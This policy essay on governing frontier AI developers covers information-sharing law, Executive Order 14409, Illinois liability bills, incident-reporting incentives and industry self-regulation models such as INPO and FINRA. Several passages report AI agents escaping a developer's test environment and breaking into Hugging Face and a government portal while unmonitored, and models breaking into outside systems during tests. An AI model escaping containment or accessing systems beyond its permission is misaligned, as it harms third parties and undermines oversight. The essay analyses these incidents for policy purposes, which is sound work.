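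The 2015 Act's limit on regulation also has a different effect when the operator is the source of the hazard. A utility's regulator loses one way of learning about weak defenses, but the utility still wants to keep intruders out. A developer's regulator might lose its best evidence that a model is dangerous. How much it would lose is unclear, because the limit covers only lawful activities and regulators usually bring enforcement actions over conduct they consider unlawful. Training and selling a risky model is mostly lawful, so the limit could matter most when an agency wants to restrict something that no rule yet forbids.

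The 2015 Act also exempts competitors from antitrust law, but only when they exchange information or help for dealing with cybersecurity threats. OpenAI and Anthropic could use this exemption to warn each other about a flaw in a contractor's test environment, but not to agree that neither would release a model before a certain date.

Both laws were written for voluntary sharing, and the 2002 Act offers less protection as rules become stricter. It does not protect information that an agency has used its legal powers to obtain, or that a company submits for a licensing or permitting decision or during regulatory proceedings. This gives developers a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to prefer that their dealings with the government stay voluntary.

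### Private meetings and who sets the agenda

Closed councils protect a target by keeping its weaknesses from attackers. Hospitals can share information about a ransomware gang without revealing to the gang which of them have old equipment. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the hospitals' warning center, argues that companies also need legal protection before they will discuss sensitive incidents. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes the protection they have lost as covering antitrust and regulatory exposure.

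Regulatory exposure is a side issue for a hospital under attack, but when a developer's agents have broken into a government portal, it may be one of the few ways the public can influence the developer. A private council that removed this exposure would help the developer avoid answering to the people it had harmed.

The council's choice of topics also matters. AI developers have every reason to tell officials about Chinese companies that copy their models, but less reason to ask whether their own tests are properly isolated or whether one of them should delay a release. Even if every member is honest, the council could spend its time on copying and recommend help with that. The firms that the developers' agents broke into would have strong views on the developers' testing and release decisions, but the council does not have to invite them because it is exempt from the usual rules on balanced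 membership.

Officials could correct some of this under ANCHOR-CI, which lets CISA's director approve and appoint members. The agency could include companies that AI agents have attacked, as well as security researchers. It could also discuss the technical details of new flaws in private and proposed safety rules in public.

### Who pays for free help

When CISA inspects a utility's network for free, taxpayers pay for an inspection the utility might otherwise have skipped. This is reasonable if an attack would mostly hurt the utility's customers, who are also taxpayers. Free help for an AI developer can encourage it to build something riskier, and it also raises the question of who pays to protect everyone else from the developer's products.

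President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies heavily on government help. It told CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate, easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators would voluntarily coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. It also directed officials to look for federal grant money for applicants developing better ways to use AI to find flaws.

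These measures are sensible ways to reduce the danger, whoever is responsible for it. A hospital with two IT staff needs help whether the attacker uses an American model or a free Chinese one. The clearinghouse might also stop several teams from wasting time on the same flaw.

But the order does not require developers to pay for the extra work their models create. Suppose a new model helps attackers find flaws faster, and 2,000 hospitals must each spend an extra $50,000 a year on patching. The hospitals or taxpayers will pay that $100 million a year. If the government then buys the hospitals access to the same model, the developer earns money from the defense against a danger it helped create.

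A fee on developers could pay for some of this work. Officials would have trouble setting it fairly, because open models and foreign companies add to the same danger, and because the developer's model may save the hospitals more than $50,000 each by finding flaws before attackers do. Anthropic has already volunteered to pay part of the cost through Project Glasswing, which is welcome, though the company decides how much to give and to whom.

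### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order's main provision for AI developers is testing before release. The White House had planned to sign a similar order in late May but canceled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against the order overnight. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. The May draft would have let the government examine models for up to 90 days. The order Trump signed on June 2 reduced this to 30, though it is not clear that the lobbying caused the change.

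The process has five steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
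4. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure before others get it.

Developers don't have to take part in the executive order's framework. The order states that the relevant section does not authorize mandatory licenses or permits for developing or releasing models. The order also creates no new civil liability, according to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*.

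Voluntary testing makes sense for a potential target of attack. A utility that invites government experts to attack its network learns where the network is weak and has its own reasons to fix it. A developer also gains from learning that its model is dangerous, but the obvious response may be to delay a product that competitors are about to match. Under the order, a developer can decline the test, and one that expects a bad result has the most reason to do so. A developer that takes the test can still release the model whatever the result.

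The process also leaves out some of the dangers that appeared in 2026. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet the threshold. The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to outside partners, but most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI could have asked the government to assess that model during development, but nothing in the order would have required OpenAI to isolate it better.

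### The unpublished framework

Officials met the August 1 deadline for turning the order's outline into a working framework, but did not publish the result. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that companies not invited to the White House's August 4 meetings did not know what the framework contained. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still secret in mid-October.

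Officials have good reasons to keep parts of the testing secret. Published hacking tests might help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on them. These reasons apply less to the procedure, but outsiders cannot tell how officials choose trusted partners or what happens after a model does worryingly well.

Secrecy may also favor some developers over others. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) relays critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A confidential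 warning about hackers gives a utility no such advantage, because a utility usually has no competitors in its area.

OpenAI worked with the government before it launched GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to a cyber model. This cooperation may not show that voluntary testing works, because the government also used compulsion. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market until the company strengthened their security. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI did this at the government's request but objected to making such a process "the long-term default."

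The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The liberal policy institute accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that officials act without public rules, clear authority from Congress or court review, and could therefore favor a political ally or punish a critic. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* likewise argues that Congress should replace closed procedures with a law.

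Others think the order is too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to Lennett. Both complaints can be true, since no published rule requires developers to make their models safe or limits what officials may demand. OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a competitor, so its cooperation that summer is poor evidence for voluntary measures. Some bills in Congress would make government access mandatory, which would at least put the demand in writing.

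### The Illinois liability shield

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers more directly than the 2015 Act does. The Act prevents lawsuits over sharing information, while the bill would have prevented many lawsuits over the disaster itself.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. It covered "critical harms", which meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either because someone used it to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because it acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

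A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on its safety assessments when it released the model. The protocol had to summarize matters such as testing, risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights. The bill set no minimum level of safety for the model, and the developer could remove trade secrets and other proprietary information from both documents.

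A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. An agreement with the agency had to let the government release information about evaluations of models already on the market. However, the bill did not require a model to pass any evaluation. If Illinois had enacted it, a voluntary test could have helped protect a developer from lawsuits even when the results were alarming.

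Under these thresholds, a developer whose AI agent caused $900 million in property damage without injuring many people could have been liable for up to the full amount. If the damage reached $1.1 billion, a developer that met the shield's conditions would have owed nothing. The shield would thus have weakened the incentive to prevent the largest disasters, whose losses most victims could not bear.

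OpenAI supported the bill, and a spokesperson said its approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and backed a different bill that would require safety plans and incident reports. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on whether a company was at fault. Requiring proof of intent or recklessness therefore held developers to a very low standard.

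A defender of the bill could reply that the public would have given up little. Victims of an AI disaster might struggle to win in court anyway, and no developer could pay for the worst disasters. In the earlier example of a $2,000 billion disaster, a developer with $500 billion would spend $2 billion a year on safety if it were sure to lose in court, but nothing if victims had only a 70 percent chance of winning. In the second case, a shield could not reduce its safety spending, and the state would at least get a published protocol in return.

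This is a reason to ask for more in return for a liability shield, and perhaps to make lawsuits easier to win, but it is a weak reason to accept SB 3444. A state can require a safety protocol without giving up anything, as Illinois soon did. SB 3444 stayed in its Senate committee through three deadline extensions, then returned to the Committee on Assignments on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July the governor signed SB 315, which requires published safety practices, incident reports and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

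### Why fear of punishment matters

The best argument for cooperation is that officials depend on what developers tell them. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI checked its own records. No inspector could have traced the agents to OpenAI without those records, and only OpenAI's engineers fully understood how the agents had escaped.

If developers expect punishment for everything they disclose, they may stop looking for problems or stop writing them down. Their lawyers may review every message to the government. Officials would learn about dangers later, perhaps after another company had made the same mistake.

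The oil and gas industry offers some evidence for this. It stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the federal government after CIPAC ended, though nobody had fined the companies for sharing. Losing a familiar legal arrangement, and perhaps trust in the department, was enough to make them stop. Developers might react even more strongly, because an oil company's findings are mostly about people who attack it, while a developer may be reporting its own wrongdoing.

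The same example shows that voluntary sharing is fragile, because the oil and gas companies had no duty to share and could withdraw. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, argued in November 2025 that voluntary sharing will weaken as participants have more to lose by being candid. A developer in that position can release less detail without breaking any rule, and outsiders may not notice what is missing.

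The record since then is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed a series of incidents, and Anthropic corrected its earlier account. The disclosures are substantial, and no law seems to have required most of them. But OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach months late, and most of the disclosures came before California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. It is still unknown how candid developers will be now that a disclosure can lead to a state lawsuit. LawAI, an AI law research institute, has already concluded that voluntary reports are insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting.

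A duty to report needs more than a statute, because staying silent can cost a developer less than reporting. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $10 million in fines, damages and lost business if it became public, and someone else has a 20 percent chance of discovering it. Reporting it costs $10 million, while staying silent costs an expected $2 million, so a developer that cares only about money will stay silent.

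Let *R* be the cost to the developer of having the incident known, *q* the chance of discovery and *P* an extra penalty for hiding it. The developer will report only if *R* is less than *q*(*R* + *P*). If *R* is $10 million and *q* is 20 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million, because 20 percent of $50 million is $10 million. If audits, whistleblowers and better detection by victims raised the chance of discovery to 80 percent, a penalty of just over $2.5 million would be enough.

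The government could instead reduce what a developer pays if it reports promptly. If that amount were below $2 million, the developer would report even without a penalty for hiding the incident. But if reporting removed the whole cost, the developer would have less reason to prevent the incident. As a compromise, the government could make a developer that reports promptly compensate its victims, say for $6 million, and waive the other $4 million. The penalty for hiding would then have to exceed $20 million.

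### Protecting the report but not the conduct

Lawmakers can also protect a report without protecting the conduct it describes. A 2022 law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, does this for the serious cyber incidents that infrastructure operators will have to report. It protects a company from lawsuits over the report and limits how regulators can use what they learn from it. It does not make the incident lawful, and a victim can still use evidence that would have existed without the report.

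For AI developers, such a rule could keep the report itself out of court while leaving the company's ordinary records open to victims. In the Hugging Face case, the rule would protect OpenAI's letter to the government but not the company's logs or its staff's messages from May. OpenAI would have little reason to write a vague letter, since the letter could not be used against it. The company could still owe damages for what its agents did.

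Regulators would need more freedom to act on a developer's report than on a utility's. If an agency learns that AI agents can escape from a developer's test environment, it should be able to order a fix and check whether other developers have the same problem. Lawmakers could allow this but forbid the agency to base a fine on the report alone. They could withdraw that protection from developers that acted recklessly or reported late. Illinois's SB 315 gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 in some cases, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

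Such rules are hard to draft because investigators can use a report to find other evidence. If an agency reads that the crucial messages date from late May, it can demand those messages and use them to fine the company, even though the report itself is inadmissible. A developer's lawyers would anticipate this. If the law also protected evidence found with the report's help, a company could shield its worst conduct by confessing to it first, and courts would have to decide which evidence investigators would have found anyway.

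Whatever lawmakers decide about punishment, they could require the developer to identify itself to the people it harmed. Hugging Face needed to know whose agents had attacked it so that it could work out what they had taken, whether or not anyone was fined.

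## Whether developers resemble polluters, and how self-regulation has worked

Under most of these cooperative arrangements, developers still decide how much danger to create. Comparing this to letting polluters regulate themselves depends on the claims that AI developers resemble polluters and that polluters regulate themselves badly. Both claims are partly true, and the exceptions affect what kind of rules would suit developers.

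### Where the comparison holds

A factory that dumps waste in a river saves the cost of treating it, and people downstream get dirty water. A developer that skips a safeguard also saves money, and many of the people who may suffer were never its customers.

In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) compares AI developers to polluters to argue that they should pay some of the public costs they cause. Frazier bases the proposal on a Vermont law for companies that emitted more than about a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases over some twenty years. They have to pay a share of what climate change costs the state, including damage from its July 2023 floods. Under a similar law for AI, if better models led to more cyberattacks, their developers would pay part of what governments spent on recovery. Frazier thinks officials could divide the bill fairly easily, since only a handful of companies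 had released the most advanced models, but calls it "a big assumption" that anyone could trace a meaningful share of attacks to advances in AI.

Polluters and AI developers also tend to know more about the danger than the people it threatens, and they can often reduce it more cheaply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, including checking the training data for security problems, making the model resist users' tricks, and watching for illicit requests. In the earlier example, 2,000 hospitals spent an extra $100 million a year on patching because a new model had made attacks easier. If the developer could stop most of those attacks by screening its customers for $10 million, it should do so, whoever pays.

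This is a reason to aim rules at developers, but it doesn't settle who should write them. The company that knows most about the danger also saves money by setting its own limits too loose, as a factory does when it decides how much waste is safe. Developers also understand the source of the danger less well than a chemical engineer does, who can usually explain where a pollutant comes from. Ball points out that researchers do not fully understand how AI models work or how to control them.

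### Rare disasters and steady smoke

An environmental agency can measure the smoke from a factory, then limit it, tax each ton, or check whether the factory is polluting less than last year. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe this way, because a careless developer and a careful one may both go decades without causing one.

Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance that ten years pass without one is about 78 percent (0.995 to the power of 50). If better safety cut each developer's risk to 0.1 percent, the chance would be about 95 percent. A decade without a disaster is likely either way, so a regulator could learn very little from it about whether the developers had been careful enough.

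Taxes and limits on measured emissions are among the best tools against pollution, but they would be hard to apply to frontier AI because its risk is hard to measure. If a decade passed without an accident, a regulator could credit expensive rules that had achieved nothing. A self-regulating industry could also take credit, and its customers would have no way to check. The difficulty of measuring the risk therefore strengthens the case for having outsiders inspect a developer's precautions before anything goes wrong.

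Smaller failures are easier to count. Anthropic has counted how often its models broke into outside systems during tests. A regulator could make every developer report a similar figure, somewhat as factories report their emissions. But a developer could lower its figure by searching its records less thoroughly, so someone would have to audit the search.

Some pollution, such as oil spills and gas leaks, is rare, sudden and hard to predict. An AI disaster would probably be more like these than like the steady smoke from a chimney.

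### Criminals between the company and the harm

AI developers differ from polluters in that most misuse of a model requires a criminal, whereas a factory's smoke reaches its neighbors directly. The June executive order directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or steal data, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

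Criminals who misuse a model help cause the harm, which is a reason not to charge its developer for all misuse the way a tax charges a factory for all its smoke. Frazier compares developers with carmakers, who are liable for defective cars but not for accidents that drivers alone cause. By that standard, a developer might have to pay when a simple trick bypassed its model's safeguards, but not for every crime committed with the model.

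However, prosecution does little good when the criminals live abroad or can't be identified, while the developer may still be able to cut off their access. Outside rules for developers therefore matter more in such cases. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no criminal was involved, and the harm came from the developer's operations about as directly as smoke comes from a factory.

### When the danger is the product

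A steel mill can filter its smoke and still sell customers the same steel, for a little more money. An AI developer may be unable to remove the hazard without removing something customers want, because many of them want a model like Claude Mythos to find flaws in software. Removing that ability would protect hospitals from some attacks, but it would also deprive them of help with repairing their own systems.

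A regulator who simply limited the dangerous ability could therefore do more harm than good. Rules about who gets the ability, and when, might work better. But self-regulation is also harder to defend when the dangerous ability is part of the product. The mill gains only the money it saves on filters, whereas a developer can charge more for a model because of the ability that makes it dangerous, so the developer's managers have more to gain from persuading themselves that the danger is small.

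These differences are reasons not to copy pollution law, but they give little reason to expect developers to supervise themselves well. The experience of other dangerous industries is better evidence on whether they will.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Other chemical companies feared that the disaster would make the public blame the whole industry and lead to strict new laws. In 1988 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. But they mostly assessed their own progress, and the association did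 little to punish those that fell behind.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) examined whether members of a chemical industry self-regulation program cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories report the toxic chemicals they release. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined tended to already pollute more than others. After joining, they improved no faster than nonmembers, and King and Lenox found signs that they improved more slowly.

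The comparison with nonmembers matters because pollution was falling across the industry. The association could have cited its members' falling emissions as proof that the program worked, even if the program had made no difference.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, and 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies. Using statistical methods meant to separate the program's effect from the effect of which companies chose to join, they estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the program. Pollution at all the plants in the study was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase is equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

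The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 companies over the same years. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69.3 percent reduction from about 4.3.

One likely reason for the difference is that accidents cost a company more than emissions do. An explosion can kill workers, wreck equipment and stop production, while legal emissions cost almost nothing and may take expensive new equipment to reduce. Accidents also make the news, and after Bhopal an explosion at one plant could hurt every chemical company's reputation, whereas few people look up a plant's emissions in a federal database. Members therefore had reason to help one another prevent accidents, which they could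 do cheaply by sharing advice, but little reason to complain about another member's emissions.

Membership may also have reassured neighbors and officials who would otherwise have pressed a company about its pollution. Or the difference may come partly from the data, because plants estimate and report their own releases. If members reported more honestly than nonmembers, they would look dirtier by comparison.

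If AI developers behaved like the chemical companies, self-regulation would work better against public embarrassments, such as agents breaking into another company, than against harm spread thinly over many victims, such as fraud committed by a model's customers. Catastrophes fit neither pattern well. Developers would have strong reason to fear one, but the chemical companies had enough accidents to learn from, and developers may not get that chance.

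### Nuclear inspections after Three Mile Island

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may be the most successful example of self-regulation in a dangerous industry. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the public and nearly bankrupted the plant's owner. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own safety standards. By the end of the year the utilities had founded INPO, and every company that ran a nuclear power plant joined.

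*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO evaluated nuclear plants. It sent teams to each plant, usually for about two weeks, and the teams included experienced staff from other utilities. They watched operators at work, examined maintenance and training, and graded the plant. INPO kept the reports from the public so that staff would talk freely. But it showed the grades to the heads of all the utilities at a yearly meeting, where a chief executive with a bad grade had to face the others.

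Rees thinks the utilities cooperated mainly because another serious accident anywhere might have led the public to demand the closure of every reactor, including the safest. A careful utility therefore had a financial interest in how a careless one ran its plant. The book's title refers to this shared risk. Most utilities also had regional monopolies, so they could share their methods without losing customers.

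Peer pressure sometimes had little effect until the government acted. INPO's inspectors had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In 1987 the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

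American reactors became more reliable during the 1980s, with far fewer unplanned shutdowns. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because it covered every reactor in the country, leaving no nonmembers for comparison, and the NRC imposed many new rules of its own after Three Mile Island. INPO's inspections also did not catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the top of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the corrosion in time.

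Under INPO, people from outside the company inspected the plants, bad results had consequences, and an agency that could close a plant was watching. Responsible Care lacked all three in its early years. Both industries feared another disaster, so fear alone does not explain why INPO's system was stronger.

### Hassabis's plan for an AI standards body

Several people want a system for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that oversees American brokers. Most firms that sell stocks and bonds to the public have to join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and reviews its penalties.

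In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a standards body under federal oversight, with independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. The industry would provide most of its funding. The body would choose a set of tests, and any company whose model scored highly enough on them would count as a "Frontier Lab". Models below that level, including most from startups and universities, would be exempt.

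At first, these companies would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. Hassabis would also encourage companies to vet important staff, protect their systems and spend enough on safety research. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among all the companies.

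| | Who joins | Who checks | Penalty for doing badly | Public agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible Care in the 1990s** | All members of the trade association | Mostly the company itself | Little or none | Regulated the plants but did not run the program |
| **INPO** | Every nuclear utility | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Pressure from other executives | The NRC can shut a plant |
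| **FINRA** | Most brokers who deal with the public | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension or expulsion | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties |
| **Hassabis's plan** | Developers of the most capable models, at first voluntarily | The standards body, with federal agencies and laboratories | None at first; later, no American release for a model that fails | Federal oversight, by an agency not yet chosen |

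In its final form, the plan would be much stronger than Responsible Care was. Outsiders would test the models, and a developer whose models failed would lose its largest market. A body that could coordinate a slowdown would also help with the race between developers.

Much depends on whether the plan gets beyond its voluntary stage. Hassabis says this could happen quickly but does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. A developer whose model might fail would have reason to argue that the tests needed more work.

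The plan also concentrates on testing before release, which would have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. INPO's teams looked at how people ran a plant from day to day. A similar visit to OpenAI in June might have found that it was not using its monitoring system on the agents that later carried out the attack. Ball's proposal to regulate the company as a whole, including the models it uses internally and its research practices, would fit the 2026 incidents better.

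### Rivals as inspectors

AI developers share a fate to some extent, though less clearly than the utilities did. OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and the calls for regulation that followed extended beyond OpenAI. But customers who lose faith in one developer can go to another, whereas a household near Three Mile Island could not easily switch to a safer utility. A moderate accident could therefore help a developer's rivals, and only a disaster bad enough to threaten the whole industry would give all developers the same interest in preventing it.

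Competition also makes INPO's method of inspection hard to copy, because an Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn a lot about how to build a better product. Antitrust law is another obstacle. Ball suggests that a government or private body could pass safety information between companies that cannot legally exchange it themselves. That body would probably need its own inspectors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that people who can test these models properly are scarce and increasingly work for private companies. Some inspectors would therefore come from the developers and might hope to return to them.

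According to Lawfare, every major American developer except Musk's xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates work on managing risk. Unlike FINRA, the forum has voluntary membership, no legal authority, and no government agency overseeing it.

### Who pays the testers

The proposed body would depend on money from the companies it tested. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid agencies to rate their bonds, and the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage investments that later failed. A seller that disliked one agency's grade could hire another agency.

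INPO was also funded by the industry it inspected, so this kind of funding doesn't always corrupt inspectors. The utilities could not choose a more lenient inspector, and each of them wanted the others' inspections to be strict. A single AI standards body with a compulsory fee would also leave developers no choice of inspector, but they might not want each other's inspections to be strict.

The Council proposes that only funders outside the industry pay for defining what counts as safe and tested, while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment and software. This would give the industry less influence over the standard it has to meet, but the rest of the money would have to come from elsewhere, most likely Congress.

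Ball's proposal runs a greater risk of repeating the problem with credit ratings. The government would license several private bodies, and developers could choose whether to submit to one. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball hopes competition between the bodies would produce better methods of oversight, which is reasonable when nobody knows the best one. But developers might prefer the least demanding body. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and these would have to work well, because victims would lose some of their right to sue in exchange for this oversight.

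Even honest, well-funded testers would have trouble with the tests themselves. The Council points out that the science of measuring what frontier models can do is not settled. Models soon master the available tests, and a certificate means less when a developer keeps changing the model afterward. The body would also hold secret findings from every major developer, which would make it an obvious target for spies. It would need the kind of protection the government gives to critical infrastructure.

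### The Treasury's version

Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar. According to the version reprinted in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The president's chief of staff was reviewing it. Officials had not settled how to fund the regulator, which tests it would use, or what the SEC would do about companies that were then privately owned.

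The proposal was partly a response to the government's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June, which both companies had complained were excessive. A permanent body with known procedures would be more predictable. Banks wanted protection from cyberattacks that use AI. Under the proposal, AI developers and banks would both have a larger role in setting safety standards.

A body that gave banks a say would be better than one that only developers controlled, since banks are among the likely victims. But banks are also large customers of AI companies and much better defended than most hospitals or town governments, so they might accept a standard that left weaker organizations exposed.

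Hassabis's plan won praise from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all wanted outside testing and a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. Amodei had earlier suggested a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to SiliconANGLE. They may agree because they see the danger and want rules that bind their rivals too, or because they expect to have a large influence on the proposed regulator. Both motives could be present, and the regulator's board, budget and penalties matter more than which motive is stronger.

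### The Roosevelt Institute's objections

*Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) accepts that a self-regulatory organization could play a narrow part in governing AI, but argues that such a body can never replace public oversight. Steele, a former Treasury official writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a liberal research group, also worries that the wrong system would lock in the advantages of a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

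The concern about established companies is partly justified. FINRA oversees thousands of brokers, so no single firm dominates it, and it can expel one without much effect on the market. An AI body might have only five or six important members, each paying a large part of its budget. Expelling one could disrupt thousands of businesses that rely on that company's models. Under Hassabis's plan, those companies would also help design the early tests, although the body would later write its own and keep them secret from developers. The exemption for less capable models would spare most startups, but a newcomer would face the full process just as it became a serious competitor.

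FINRA's history is another reason for caution. A 2009 review ordered by its board found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. The SEC, which oversees FINRA, had missed them as well, so placing a private regulator under a public agency does not guarantee good oversight.

### What the Constitution allows

Frazier, who had proposed the AI superfund, followed in August 2026 with a paper on whether a FINRA for AI would survive in court, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Frazier sees a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority, because the government has less expertise than the developers, writes rules slowly and sometimes acts arbitrarily. But Frazier warns that audited self-regulation has failed in similar ways before, and that its supporters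 may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

The best-known barrier is a limit on giving government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. Courts have generally accepted FINRA because the SEC supervises it, but they have become stricter about what supervision requires. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against a private regulator for horse racing because the agency supervising it could not change its rules. Congress then gave the agency that power. In 2024, another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision.

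An AI standards body that could keep a model off the American market would face the same problem. A public agency would probably need the power to rewrite the body's rules and to review a refusal before it took effect. The agency would need its own experts to do that well, but the shortage of government experts is one of the main reasons for using a private body. INPO's history also suggests that the agency would need expertise, since INPO's inspections worked best when a competent public agency backed them.

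Frazier thinks other countries might accept an independent body more readily than one run by the American government alone. But the Council on Foreign Relations expects allies to hesitate because American companies would be paying for it.

### From a draft order to "self-policing"

The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for the most advanced developers, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An order could have set up a voluntary body, but a general power to keep models off the market would almost certainly need a law from Congress, as FINRA's powers did.

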